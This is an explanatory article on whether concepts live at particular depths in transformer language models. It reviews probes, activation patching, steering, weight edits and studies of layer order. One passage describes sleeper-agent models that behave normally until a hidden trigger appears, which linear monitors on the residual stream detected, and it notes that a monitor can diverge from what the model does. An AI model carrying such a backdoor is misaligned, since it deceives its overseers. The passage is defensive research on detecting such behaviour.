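# Is it safe to assume that concepts live at particular depths when probing or editing models?

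## What it means for a concept to be at a layer

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It computes each prediction in a fixed number of successive steps called layers. Interpretability researchers study the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, usually hoping to explain, monitor or change its behaviour. In many of their methods, they first pick a layer, then read the numbers there, for example to detect lying, or change them, for example to correct a wrong fact.

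Choosing a layer to probe or edit assumes that the concept has a particular depth in the network. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, calls the search for a single "best layer" the dominant approach in the field. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that localisation can find the components where a behaviour is "most decodable or most causally influential". These are two different findings, because a concept can be easiest to read at one layer and have its effect at another. A reader told only that a concept is "at layer 15" can't tell which of the two has been shown.

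### How a transformer passes information along

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*). Each layer then adds to every token's vector twice, first from an attention block and then from an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. For each token, the attention block computes how relevant the other tokens are (in most language models, only the earlier ones count) and copies information from them. The MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

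If x_l stands for a token's vector after layer l, the whole update is

x_l = x_(l−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention block takes x_(l−1) as input, and the MLP block takes the same vector plus the attention output. The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before it enters each block. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns it into a score for every possible next token.

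Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so the vector after layer 20 is the original token vector plus the outputs of forty blocks, two per layer. Whatever a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a transformer do this, perhaps because space in the stream is scarce. But a concept that shows up after layer 10 will probably still be there after layer 11, whether or not layer 11 has anything to do with it.

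The residual stream is also the only channel between components in different layers of a standard transformer, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition. Any information that passes from layer 3 to layer 5 must therefore travel in a vector that layer 4 can also alter.

Not every new model fits this picture. *GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some designs that keep several residual streams side by side and others that let a layer draw selectively on the outputs of much earlier layers. Some of the multi-stream designs are already used in recent large language models. In either kind of model, "the residual stream at layer 12" is an incomplete description.

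Depth is a layer's position, often given as a fraction of the total, so layer 16 of 32 is at 50%. Layer numbers can also be slightly misleading because papers start counting in different places. Henry numbers the first layer's output 0, but the software library that the activations come from uses 0 for the token vectors before any layer has run, so Henry's layer 10 is the library's layer 11.

### The tools

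Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. It need not have a human name, though most research deals with concepts that do: negation, a face, a country's capital. The simplest way to look for one is to run the model on texts with the concept and texts without it, record the stream at some layer, and subtract the averages:

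v = (mean of x_l with the concept) − (mean of x_l without it)

This v is a concept direction. Projecting a new vector onto v gives a number that roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. The concept may well have other directions too. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that controls refusal, for example, may not capture all the ways the model represents refusal.

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts from x_l, the stream at layer l, whether a concept is present. The researcher fits a matrix W and an offset b on labelled examples, so that W·x_l + b gives the prediction, and then measures accuracy on new examples. High accuracy means that the stream at that layer contains the information in an easily readable form. Careful researchers also fit the same kind of probe to random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the accuracy on the real labels is evidence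 of little except the probe's flexibility.

Concept directions and probes leave the model's computation alone. To find out what causes what, researchers have to interfere with it.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into the same place in another run, then lets that run continue. If M is a measure of the output, such as the score of the right answer, the effect of the patch is M(normal run) − M(patched run). Causal tracing is a form of patching for facts that corrupts the subject of a sentence with noise and then restores the clean activations a few at a time.

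Ablation takes something away to see what depends on it. A researcher can set the output of a whole block to zero, or to its average. The other option is to remove one direction from the stream, by subtracting whatever part of the vector lies along it:

x′ = x − ((x·v) / (v·v)) v

Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction v to an activation x while the model runs, giving x′ = x + αv, where α sets the strength and may be negative. The parameters don't change, so the model goes back to normal once the researcher stops adding the vector.

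A weight edit permanently replaces a parameter matrix W with W + ΔW. In ROME, a well-known method for rewriting single facts, ΔW is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column vector and one row vector. It adds the column vector to the matrix's output, scaled by the dot product of the input and the row vector.

### Five claims in one phrase

With these tools in hand, "the concept is at layer L" splits into five claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

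Saying that a concept is at a layer may mean that a probe can read it there, which is often a very easy test to pass. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe with access to the full vector told two tasks apart with perfect accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. The paper attributes this to the tasks' different vocabularies, since one used words like "left" and "right" and the other used "True" and "False". The full probe's accuracy therefore could not single out a layer, although intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

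Saying that a concept is at a layer may mean that the layer *writes* it, so that what the layer adds to the residual stream differs between texts with and without the concept. Probing the stream at one depth can't show this, because the stream also contains what earlier layers wrote. Showing it requires at least comparing the stream before and after the layer.

A concept can also be at a layer in the sense that the layer *uses* it, meaning that what the layer computes depends on the concept. Patching and ablation test for this, and their results can contradict a probe's. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports that probes could recover nesting depth and distance from the residual stream of small models trained on strings of brackets. Removing those directions from the stream had little effect on accuracy, but blocking a single attention link,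 to the bracket at the top of the stack, made accuracy collapse. Further interventions inside the attention computation showed that the same quantities helped set up that link, so the small effect of removing them from the stream did not mean they were unused. It is hard to prove that a model does not use something. Barez and colleagues point out that behaviour may stay the same after an ablation only because a spare copy, or another pathway, did the job.

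The direction of a probe isn't enough to show what drives the model's behaviour either. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truthfulness and used a sparse autoencoder, a network built for the purpose, to break the model's activations into separate features. Intervening on the features that best matched the probe's direction flipped the model's behaviour 6.1% of the time. When the selection also took account of how active the features were, the rate rose to 17.6%, which is still low.

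The fourth possible meaning is that the layer's parameters *store* the concept, or the knowledge that produces it. A layer can write a concept without storing it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard account of how a model completes a sentence about the location of the Space Needle. Early MLP blocks retrieve the fact at the tokens that name the building, and later attention blocks carry it to the final token. On that account, the late layers write "Seattle" at the final token, but the knowledge is stored in the parameters of much earlier layers.

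Finally, it may only mean that one can *change behaviour from* that layer. A successful intervention is enough to show this, but it is weak evidence of what the layer normally does, because an intervention can make a layer do something it never did before.

### Six layers and one concept

A small invented model shows how much these claims can differ. It has six layers and detects whether a sentence contains a negation, which half of the sentences do. One coordinate of the residual stream at the final token carries the concept, plus noise from unrelated material. This noise varies from sentence to sentence and is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

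Layer 1 adds nothing to the negation coordinate, but at an earlier token its MLP block detects the word "never" and writes a signal there. Layer 2 adds +1 to the coordinate if the sentence is negative and −1 if it is not, so the two classes are now 2 apart. Layer 3 copies the signal over from the earlier token and adds another 0.5 in the same direction, which widens the gap to 3. Layer 4 does not change the coordinate. Layer 5 checks whether the value is above or below zero and writes "yes" or "no" into a separate answer coordinate. Layer 6 adds enough unrelated material to the negation coordinate to double the noise, but does not change the answer coordinate.

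The best possible probe on the negation coordinate puts its threshold halfway between the class averages. It misclassifies a sentence when noise pushes that sentence across the threshold, so its accuracy is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below gap ÷ (2 × noise). (Gap divided by noise is the one-dimensional version of the separation score that Henry tracks through real models, which is the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within the classes.) The last column of the table shows how often the model answers "yes" when the negation coordinate from a negative sentence is patched into a run on a sentence without negation. Without the patch, the figure would be 7%.

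| After layer | Gap | Noise | Best probe accuracy | "Yes" after patching here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 7% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 93% | 7% |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 77% | 7% |

A researcher who tries a probe at every layer finds that layers 3, 4 and 5 tie for the best score. With a finite set of test sentences, chance will decide which of them scores highest. If layer 4 does, the "best layer" for negation is one that does nothing with negation. The model writes the concept at layers 2 and 3 and uses it at layer 5. The knowledge behind it is in the parameters of layer 2 and, for the word "never", of layer 1, where a probe at the final token finds nothing.

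A probe that is given the whole vector would still score 93% after layer 6, because it could read the model's answer from the answer coordinate. Late in a network, a probe trained to detect a concept can end up detecting the model's output instead.

Ablating layer 4 by setting its output to zero changes nothing, because its contribution to this coordinate was already zero. Editing layer 4 can still have a large effect. Suppose an editor changes its weights so that it reads the negation coordinate and adds −2 times the value it finds, which turns a value c into c − 2c = −c. (In matrix terms this is ΔW = −2uuᵀ, where u is the unit vector along the coordinate, a rank-one change of the kind described above.) Layer 5 then does the same computation as before on a value with the opposite sign, and the model's accuracy drops from 93% to 7%. The edit works because all the information about negation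 that reaches layer 5 passes layer 4 first.

Steering works in the same range of layers. Subtracting 3 from the coordinate after layer 4 moves the average negative sentence from +1.5 to −1.5, and the share of negative sentences to which the model answers "yes" falls from 93% to 7%. Subtracting 3 after layer 1, 2 or 3 has the same effect, because the layers in between only add their own contributions to the coordinate. After layer 5, the same subtraction still moves the coordinate, and a probe there would detect the shift, but the answer doesn't change because layer 5 has already written it and no later layer reads the coordinate. One could still change the answer coordinate at that point, but that would be steering the answer rather than the concept.

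Real models are more complicated than the example. Several layers may read the same concept, and later layers may partly undo a steering edit, so we shouldn't expect steering to work equally well at four consecutive layers. Still, the example needed only two ordinary features to separate the five claims, a residual stream that sums layer outputs and layers that do different jobs.

### What a monitor, a steering method and an editor need

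For monitoring, it is often enough that the concept is readable. Barez and colleagues describe a test on "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a hidden trigger appears in the input. Simple linear detectors on the residual stream distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones with a score above 99%, where guessing scores 50%. The detectors did not have to follow the model's own reasoning to be useful as an alarm. If the monitor is supposed to predict what the model will do, the model must also use the information the monitor reads. In the six-layer model, a monitor after layer 3 would still detect negation correctly after the edit to layer 4, while the model gave the opposite answer.

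A steering method needs a layer where an intervention can change behaviour, which in practice means that some later layer still uses the concept. The layer doesn't have to write the concept or be where a probe scores highest. To estimate the direction, though, the researcher needs some layer where the classes differ. In the example, there is no gap between the classes after layer 1, but a direction estimated after layer 3 works when applied after layer 1.

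Which layer to edit depends on the purpose of the edit. To change the model's answer to a particular question, an editor can use any layer where an edit changes that behaviour, such as layer 4. To remove the knowledge itself, so that neither another pathway in the model nor a determined user can bring it back, the editor has to change the layers whose parameters store it, which here are layers 1 and 2. After the edit to layer 4, a probe after layer 3 can still decode negation with 93% accuracy.

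## The view that concepts have characteristic depths

The invented six-layer model writes negation at layers 2 and 3 because it was designed to. Some researchers think training gives real models a comparable arrangement. A layer can only use what earlier layers have written, so a model has to compute simple properties of a text before it can combine them into complicated ones. On this view, concepts become available in a rough order, each within its own band of depths, and the order is much the same across models. A researcher who wants to detect sarcasm or rewrite a fact could then rule out most of the layers before running any experiment.

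### BERT and the classical pipeline

The best-known evidence comes from BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in hidden words in a sentence rather than to continue a text. Before models of this kind, engineers usually analysed language with a chain of separate programs. A tagger labelled each word as a noun, verb and so on, and a parser worked out the grammar. Later programs picked out names, determined who did what to whom (semantic roles) and matched expressions that refer to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT performs these steps in the same order from its early layers to its late ones.

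"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" kept BERT's weights fixed and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe saw only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. The paper used two measures that combine layers instead of probing one layer at a time, because information about a phrase can sit in several layers at once and upper layers sometimes discard it.

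For the centre of gravity, the probe reads a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers. The weights s_l are positive and add up to 1, and the probe learns them during its training. The measure is the average layer number under those weights:

centre of gravity = Σ l · s_l, for l from 0 to L

Layer 0 stands for the token vectors before any layer has run. For the expected layer, Tenney and colleagues trained a series of probes, where probe l could use layers 0 to l but nothing above. If Δ_l is the improvement in score from adding layer l, then

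expected layer = Σ l · Δ_l / Σ Δ_l, for l from 1 to L

This is roughly the average depth at which an example becomes solvable, excluding examples that layer 0 already solves and those the full model never solves.

The negation coordinate in the six-layer model shows why the expected layer improves on a layer sweep. Accuracy rises by 34 points when the probe can also read layer 2, by another 9 points with layer 3, and not at all after that, so the expected layer is (2 × 34 + 3 × 9) / 43, or about 2.2. The sweep ended in a tie between layers 3, 4 and 5, although layers 4 and 5 add nothing to the concept. A cumulative probe comes closer to finding the layers that write a concept because it measures only what each layer adds to the earlier ones.

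In the 24-layer version of BERT, both measures gave the order expected from the pipeline: parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles, then coreference. The 12-layer model had generally the same order, with each task at about the same position relative to the top. Tenney and colleagues call this a "stretching effect", and it is a decent argument for giving depth as a fraction of the model's layers.

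The two measures agreed much less about where each step happens. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many of the easy examples. The results therefore support the claim that coreference comes later than parts of speech, but not any particular layer number for coreference.

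A task can also have an average depth without being concentrated near it. On two of the more semantic tasks, the mixing weights were close to uniform, so the probe drew on all layers about equally. Perfectly uniform weights over layers 0 to 24 have a centre of gravity of 12, the same as weights placed entirely on layer 12. Tenney and colleagues noticed this spread. They wrote that syntactic information was easier to localise and left open whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise.

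Niu, Lu and Penn went further in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (2022), re-examining this and similar work and concluding that the pipeline-like separation lacked conclusive support. With their own probe, GridLoc, they examined token positions, training rounds and random seeds as well as layers, and found stronger regularities in the first three than in layer depth. They still thought BERT's structure reflected linguistic categories, but considered layer depth a poor way to explain it.

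Individual sentences can break the order even where it holds on average. One of Tenney and colleagues' examples is "he smoked toronto in the playoffs". In the early layers, the probes label "toronto" as a place. The label changes to an organisation, the sports team, only after a probe can detect that Toronto is what was "smoked". Here the type of name depends on the word's semantic role, which the classical pipeline would identify later.

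The order might also be specific to BERT. In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) probed two related models layer by layer and found that one, ELECTRA, tends to encode linguistic knowledge in deeper layers. They attribute such differences to the training objective and the architecture. A depth measured in one model may therefore not apply to another trained on a different task, even if the two look similar.

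### Simple and complex concepts

BERT is small and old, and the tasks were about grammar. In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to models that generate text and to concepts closer to the ones people want to monitor. They hypothesize that simple concepts become readable in shallow layers and complex ones only in deeper layers.

Jin and colleagues trained a separate linear probe at every layer of nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and 18 to 40 layers. The probes predicted the answers to yes-or-no questions from nine datasets on facts, emotions and reasoning. To rank the datasets by difficulty, they also asked three chat models the questions directly and averaged the models' accuracy.

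| Dataset | Question | Accuracy when asked directly | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is this film review positive? | 94% | Sudden rise in middle layers |
| Cities | Is this claim about a city's location true? | 92% | Sudden rise in middle layers |
| STSA | Is this sentence from a film review positive? | 91% | Sudden rise in middle layers |
| HateEval | Is this tweet hate speech? | 76% | Settles early |
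| Counterfact | Is this factual statement true? | 71% | Slow rise, needs deeper layers |
| StrategyQA | Multi-step general-knowledge questions | 70% | Peaks in the middle, then falls |
| Sarcasm | Is this headline sarcastic? | 66% | Sudden rise in middle layers |
| CommonClaim | Is this everyday claim true? | 65% | Settles early |
| Coinflip | Is the coin still heads up? | 59% | Peaks in the middle, then falls |

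Jin and colleagues count Counterfact, StrategyQA and Coinflip as complex and the other six as easy, and they report a significant correlation between the direct answers and the probe results. But the right-hand column does not follow the accuracy column closely. The three datasets on which the chat models scored highest become readable only in the middle layers, while CommonClaim, on which they scored lower than on any other dataset except Coinflip, settles early. The two reasoning tasks peak in the middle of the network rather than near the end.

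The link between ease and shallowness is partly circular, because Jin and colleagues sorted datasets into easy and complex partly by whether probes succeeded at shallow or middle depths. Early convergence is also ambiguous. If a probe's accuracy levels off at layer 5, for example, the concept may be fully readable by then, or it may be only partly readable and never become more so. Jin and colleagues observe that all models converge early on tasks where accuracy changes little.

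Their summary measures also need care. The "jumping point" is the first depth at which accuracy is at least 1.1 times that of the layer before. The "converging point" is meant to mark where accuracy levels off, but the printed formula gives the *last* layer whose accuracy differs by less than 3% from the layer before, which would be the final layer on any curve that stays flat to the end. The early converging points in the results make sense only if they mark the start of the plateau.

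Comparisons within a dataset are more reliable. Different models produced similar curves on the same dataset, and larger models in a family usually converged earlier and reached a higher peak. But on HateEval and Counterfact, some models converged at much deeper layers than others of similar size. When Jin and colleagues put a meaningless "aaa" or "bbb" in front of the text, Gemma-2B's accuracy curves moved towards later layers, and storing its weights at 8-bit precision had a similar effect. A monitor placed at the earliest layer that works on clean text could therefore be too early for messy text.

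### Four stages of inference

Researchers can also study what kind of work each part of the network does without starting from a list of concepts. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that language models go through four stages, which they call detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. They draw on 16 models from five families, the largest with 6.9 billion parameters.

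They first deleted one layer at a time from eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers so that the later one ran first. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and changes near the two ends caused most of the harm. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

On this account, early layers join fragments into words and names during detokenization. In Pythia 2.8B, Lad and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 that moves information from the earlier fragments of a long word such as "shenanigans" to its last fragment. Attention in early layers also falls mostly on nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth. The collapse after removing the first layer fits this account, but it is weak evidence about concepts. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is an extension of the token vectors. Without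 it, the rest of the network receives input unlike anything in training, so most of its abilities would fail whatever the first layer computes.

Feature engineering is the stage where probes can read a word's meaning from the model's activations. Lad and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "bank" beside a river and "bank" in a robbery. Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then declined. They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to get a provisional next-token prediction. These predictions were still very uncertain in the middle layers, so the model represented the sense of "bank" before it had a clear prediction of the next word.

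The uncertainty starts to fall from about the midpoint, in a stage called prediction ensembling, where many components jointly push towards plausible next tokens. Lad and colleagues counted "prediction neurons", whose output raises the scores of particular tokens, and found they become common in the second half and peak at roughly 85% of depth. To test whether these neurons work as a group, they trained probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several prediction neurons were more accurate than probes on any single one, and sometimes more accurate than the model's own top prediction.

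Near the end, "suppression neurons", which lower the scores of particular tokens, outnumber the prediction neurons. The proposed role of these last layers is residual sharpening, which means removing features that no longer help and narrowing the choice of token. The conference version of the paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2025), calls this stage "residual calibration". In some models, swapping the last two layers was about as damaging as removing the first layer, while GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions.

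Deleting a layer from either of the two middle stages had little effect, and swapping adjacent layers did even less harm. This is a problem for assigning a concept to a single layer, such as layer 17, because the model usually works without it. It is less of a problem for the claim that a concept belongs to a band of ten layers. Lad and colleagues make only the weaker claim, and they say that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

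### How a model recalls a fact

The most detailed account of this kind covers a single task, completing a factual sentence. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues blocked attention from the final token to chosen earlier tokens over a range of layers. The layers where this made the answer worse showed where information moved to the final token. Their account broadly matches the standard one for the Space Needle sentence, in which early MLP blocks process the subject and attention blocks act later, but it describes the steps more exactly. At "Needle", the last token of the subject, the early MLP blocks add many attributes at once, whether or not they are relevant to the sentence. Information about the relation, "is in the city of", then moves to the final token. After that, attention at the final token extracts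 the relevant attribute from the enriched vector at "Needle".

This is good support for an ordered computation, because blocking the same link does different amounts of damage at different depths. It also shows that a depth means little without a token position. Nor does the order settle where the fact is stored. Geva and colleagues found that the attention heads which extract the attribute often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own parameters, so the early MLP blocks are not the only candidates. (Causal tracing also points to MLP blocks at the subject, but what that implies for editing is a separate dispute.)

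### When the first answer comes too late

If steps have an order, a model should fail when one step finishes too late for the next. To complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" in a single pass, a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Suppose Lennon becomes available after layer a, and layer b is the last layer that can look up his spouse. The second lookup can work only if a is smaller than b. Otherwise the model fails, even if it correctly completes "The performer of *Imagine* is" and "The spouse of John Lennon is" as separate prompts.

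Biran, Gottesman and colleagues tested this in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They found that models resolve the intermediate person in early layers and work on the second hop only in later ones. On questions the model got wrong, they copied the activation from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the model from there, a method they call back-patching. The second lookup can then use layers that had already run before the first answer was available. For up to 66% of these questions, at least one such patch produced the right answer.

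That is probably the most direct evidence for the view, since the intervention changes little except the depth at which information becomes available. But the 66% counts a question as solved if any of the attempted patches works, and identifying that patch requires knowing the right answer, so it is not the success rate of a usable method. Back-patching also runs some layers twice, and the extra computation might help by itself. Lad and colleagues found that just repeating layers at around 80–90% of depth improved benchmark scores. A fair comparison would give the model the same extra layers without moving the intermediate answer to where the second lookup can use it.

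The argument orders the steps within one computation but doesn't assign each concept to a fixed layer. If the prompt names John Lennon, information about him is available from the start. If the model has to infer who performed *Imagine*, that information becomes available later. A researcher who fits a probe for Lennon on sentences that name him may well choose a layer that is too early for the two-hop question. The limit also applies only within a single pass. If the model writes "John Lennon" before continuing, it processes those tokens from layer 1, and the second lookup can use every layer.

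### Depth profiles in newer studies

Most of this work is on finished models, but Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed concepts through training. They took 200 word senses, such as "earthquake" and "joy", in several languages and, for each, found the 500 MLP neurons whose activity best predicted whether a sentence contained it. Their most detailed results come from BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model with 24 layers.

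Before training, the first layer had more of these concept neurons than any other layer. An untrained network can't have learned the concept of an earthquake, so this must reflect the words themselves. The concentration in the first layer grew even stronger early in training. By step 100,000, some concept neurons remained in the first layers, few were around layer 10, and two new peaks had formed above it. The distribution changed little after that.

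The neurons that different languages share for the same concept were mostly in layers 10 to 17, or about 42–71% of depth. By the end of training, any two languages shared around a sixth of their top 500 neurons for a concept. When Riemenschneider and Frank activated neurons identified from Spanish sentences about earthquakes, the model wrote about earthquakes in Spanish at step 10,000 but mostly in English at step 400,000. This suggests that the neurons identified at the later step represent something more general than Spanish vocabulary. If concepts have characteristic depths, models therefore acquire them during training, and a layer that suits one checkpoint may not suit an earlier one.

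Features tied to particular languages are distributed differently across layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.2 1B for those tied to one of 15 languages. They found 540, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine to 15 languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. This is consistent with the model converting each language into a shared form and later converting the result back.

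Adding the language-specific features to the activations could shift the model's output towards the corresponding language, so the features do more than correlate with that language. But Andrylie and colleagues steered with many features across several layers at once, so their result doesn't show whether the features' depth matters.

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) clustered the activations at each layer instead of choosing concepts in advance, then had a language model label the clusters as syntactic, semantic or mixed. Syntactic clusters kept a high share through the first half of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the first two thirds of Qwen3-8B. After that, their share fell and mixed clusters became more common. Specht and colleagues call this partly consistent with the BERT results. The finding is useful support because the method doesn't depend on tasks taken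 from a pipeline, but the clusters covered a median of only 45% of tokens across their models, and coverage was lower in late layers than in early ones.

Text and images may differ too. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, fitted a simple region to the activations of each concept, namely a cone around their average direction, cut off at a minimum and a maximum vector length. If ρ₊ is the share of new examples of the concept that fall inside the region and ρ₋ the share of non-examples that do, the separation score is

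ρ₊ / (ρ₊ + ρ₋)

A score of 0.5 means no separation. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, textual concepts generally became more entangled towards the later layers, while several image encoders separated visual concepts more sharply in their final layers.

The contrast is smaller than it sounds. The visual concepts averaged only 0.50 to 0.55 over all layers, so most of them were barely separate. The fall was steepest for what Tang and colleagues call lexical concepts, which are groups of identical or related tokens. The current word is obvious at the input, but keeping it prominent becomes less and less useful because the model has to predict the next word. Lad and colleagues' probes for word sense improved up to the middle layers, where word identity may already have been fading. Both curves can be right, because the string of letters "bank" and its meaning as the edge of a river are different concepts.

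### What the view predicts

If concepts have characteristic depths, a layer sweep on one model should narrow the search in another. There would be no reason to expect this if only trial could find the right layer. The prediction holds for the two sizes of BERT and, loosely, for Jin and colleagues' models when compared on the same dataset, but it doesn't hold for ELECTRA.

The view also implies that before the layer where a model computes a concept, even a very flexible probe should do no better than it could from the words alone. If concepts were spread over the whole network, there would be no such lower limit. To test for one, a researcher has to measure how well the words alone would do by running the same probe on layer 0 or on an untrained network. Without that comparison, a probe on the first layer of Riemenschneider and Frank's untrained model would have seemed to show that the model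 could detect earthquakes.

The timing of an intermediate result should also matter, even when the result itself stays the same. Moving it to an earlier layer should let a later step succeed where it would have failed, and delaying it should cause failures. Back-patching supports the first prediction, though the extra computation may explain the improvement.

Finally, if the view is right, deleting the band of layers that builds a concept should hurt tasks that need that concept and largely spare the rest. Lad and colleagues intervened on individual layers and tested the models on three benchmarks: choosing a sensible ending for a passage, answering school science questions and predicting the last word of a passage. Results were similar on all three, with severe harm from interventions on the first and last layers and little harm from those in between. This doesn't refute the prediction,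 because these broad tasks probably share most of the concepts they need, and removing one layer leaves the rest of its band intact. A proper test would delete whole bands and use pairs of tasks that differ in a single concept.

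## The view that concepts are spread across depth

A model may still work without one of its middle layers because it can rely on the other layers in the same narrow band, or perhaps because the concept never depended on a narrow band. On the second view, many layers each contribute part of a concept, and once some of it is in the residual stream, every later layer can read it and add to it. Probing or editing results would then improve gradually over many layers up to the "best layer", and neighbouring layers would do nearly as well.

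### Why the residual stream favours it

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the strength of a concept after layer L is a running total. If v is the concept direction and u_l is everything that layer l adds, then

x_L · v = x_0 · v + Σ u_l · v, for l from 1 to L

Later layers receive only the sum of what earlier layers added. Ten layers that add 0.3 each therefore leave the same signal as one layer that adds 3, and nothing in the formula makes the single-layer case more likely.

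*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), a research note from Anthropic, gives a further reason to expect layers to share work. If one layer adds f(x) to the residual stream x, the next adds g(x + f(x)). When f(x) is small compared with x, the second layer receives almost the same input as the first, so the two work nearly in parallel. A model could then split one step of a computation between them. Lindsey and colleagues think this might be quite natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps.

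### A prediction that builds up

Gradual construction is easiest to see in the model's provisional predictions. The logit lens, which a pseudonymous writer called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, gets these by assuming that early layers use the same coordinates as the last one, which is only roughly true. The tuned lens, introduced by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, first applies a learned correction for each layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, give it as

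x′ = x + (W_l x + b_l)

Training chooses the matrix W_l and the offset b_l to make the prediction from x′ as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The method is based on iterative refinement, the idea that each layer slightly improves the current prediction.

An invented example shows how this undermines the idea of a "right layer". Suppose a model is choosing between "Seattle" and "Portland", and the odds of Seattle over Portland start at 1 to 100. Ten layers then each add 0.5 to Seattle's score, which multiplies the odds by about 1.65. The odds are 0.9 to 1 after nine layers and 1.5 to 1 after the tenth. The logit lens therefore shows the top answer changing at the tenth layer, even though that layer added the same amount as each of the previous nine.

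Real models show something like this in their second half. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) skipped layers and measured how much the computations in later layers changed. Layers in the second half had little influence on the layers after them and mainly refined the output probabilities. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found a similar pattern in protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words. In one with 15 billion parameters, skipping much of the second half barely affected the remaining layers. ESM3 was a partial exception, since skipping layers in its first half also had little effect.

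This is weaker support for the view than it may seem, because layers in the first half of the language models did appear to build on one another's output, as a pipeline would require. The evidence also concerns predictions, which aren't concepts. Henry points out that the logit lens is poorly suited to concepts such as credibility or refusal, because they don't correspond to any particular word.

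### Skipping, shuffling and repeating layers

If many layers contribute to the same things, their order shouldn't matter much. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, each of whom adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on. They kept the first and last few layers in place and rearranged the rest, mainly in Llama2-7B (32 layers) and BERT-Large (24 layers). The table ranks the variants by the models' average performance on several benchmarks.

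| Harm | How the middle layers ran |
|---|---|
| Least | All in parallel, with their averaged output fed back in for three rounds |
| 2 | One after another in random order (average of ten shuffles) |
| 3 | In reverse order |
| 4 | All in parallel, once |
| 5 | Not at all |
| Most | As repeated copies of the centre layer |

Reversing the layers did less harm than skipping them, so a layer can still be useful when its input comes from a different layer than usual. Sun and colleagues infer that the middle layers share one representation space. Activation similarities also support this, since they divide the 40 layers of Llama2-13B into four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, one large middle group, and the last layer or two.

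A shared space doesn't make the layers interchangeable, though. Replacing middle layers with copies of the centre layer quickly reduced the models to guessing, and was much worse than skipping the same layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions. They also found that repeating the centre layer pushed activations out of the shared space, which would hurt performance regardless of what the replaced layers did.

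Layer order mattered most for mathematics and reasoning. With some of its layers run in parallel, Llama2-7B set up a word problem about clothing prices correctly but calculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Reordering also hurt Pythia-6.9B more than Llama2 and Mistral.

Later work let the order of layers vary with the question. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) searched for a separate sequence of layers for each question. For more than 75% of the questions the model already answered correctly, the search found a shorter sequence that also gave the right answer. For more than 60% of the questions the model got wrong, it found a sequence that gave the right answer. The similarly titled *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) trained a small "router" network to choose a sequence without searching.

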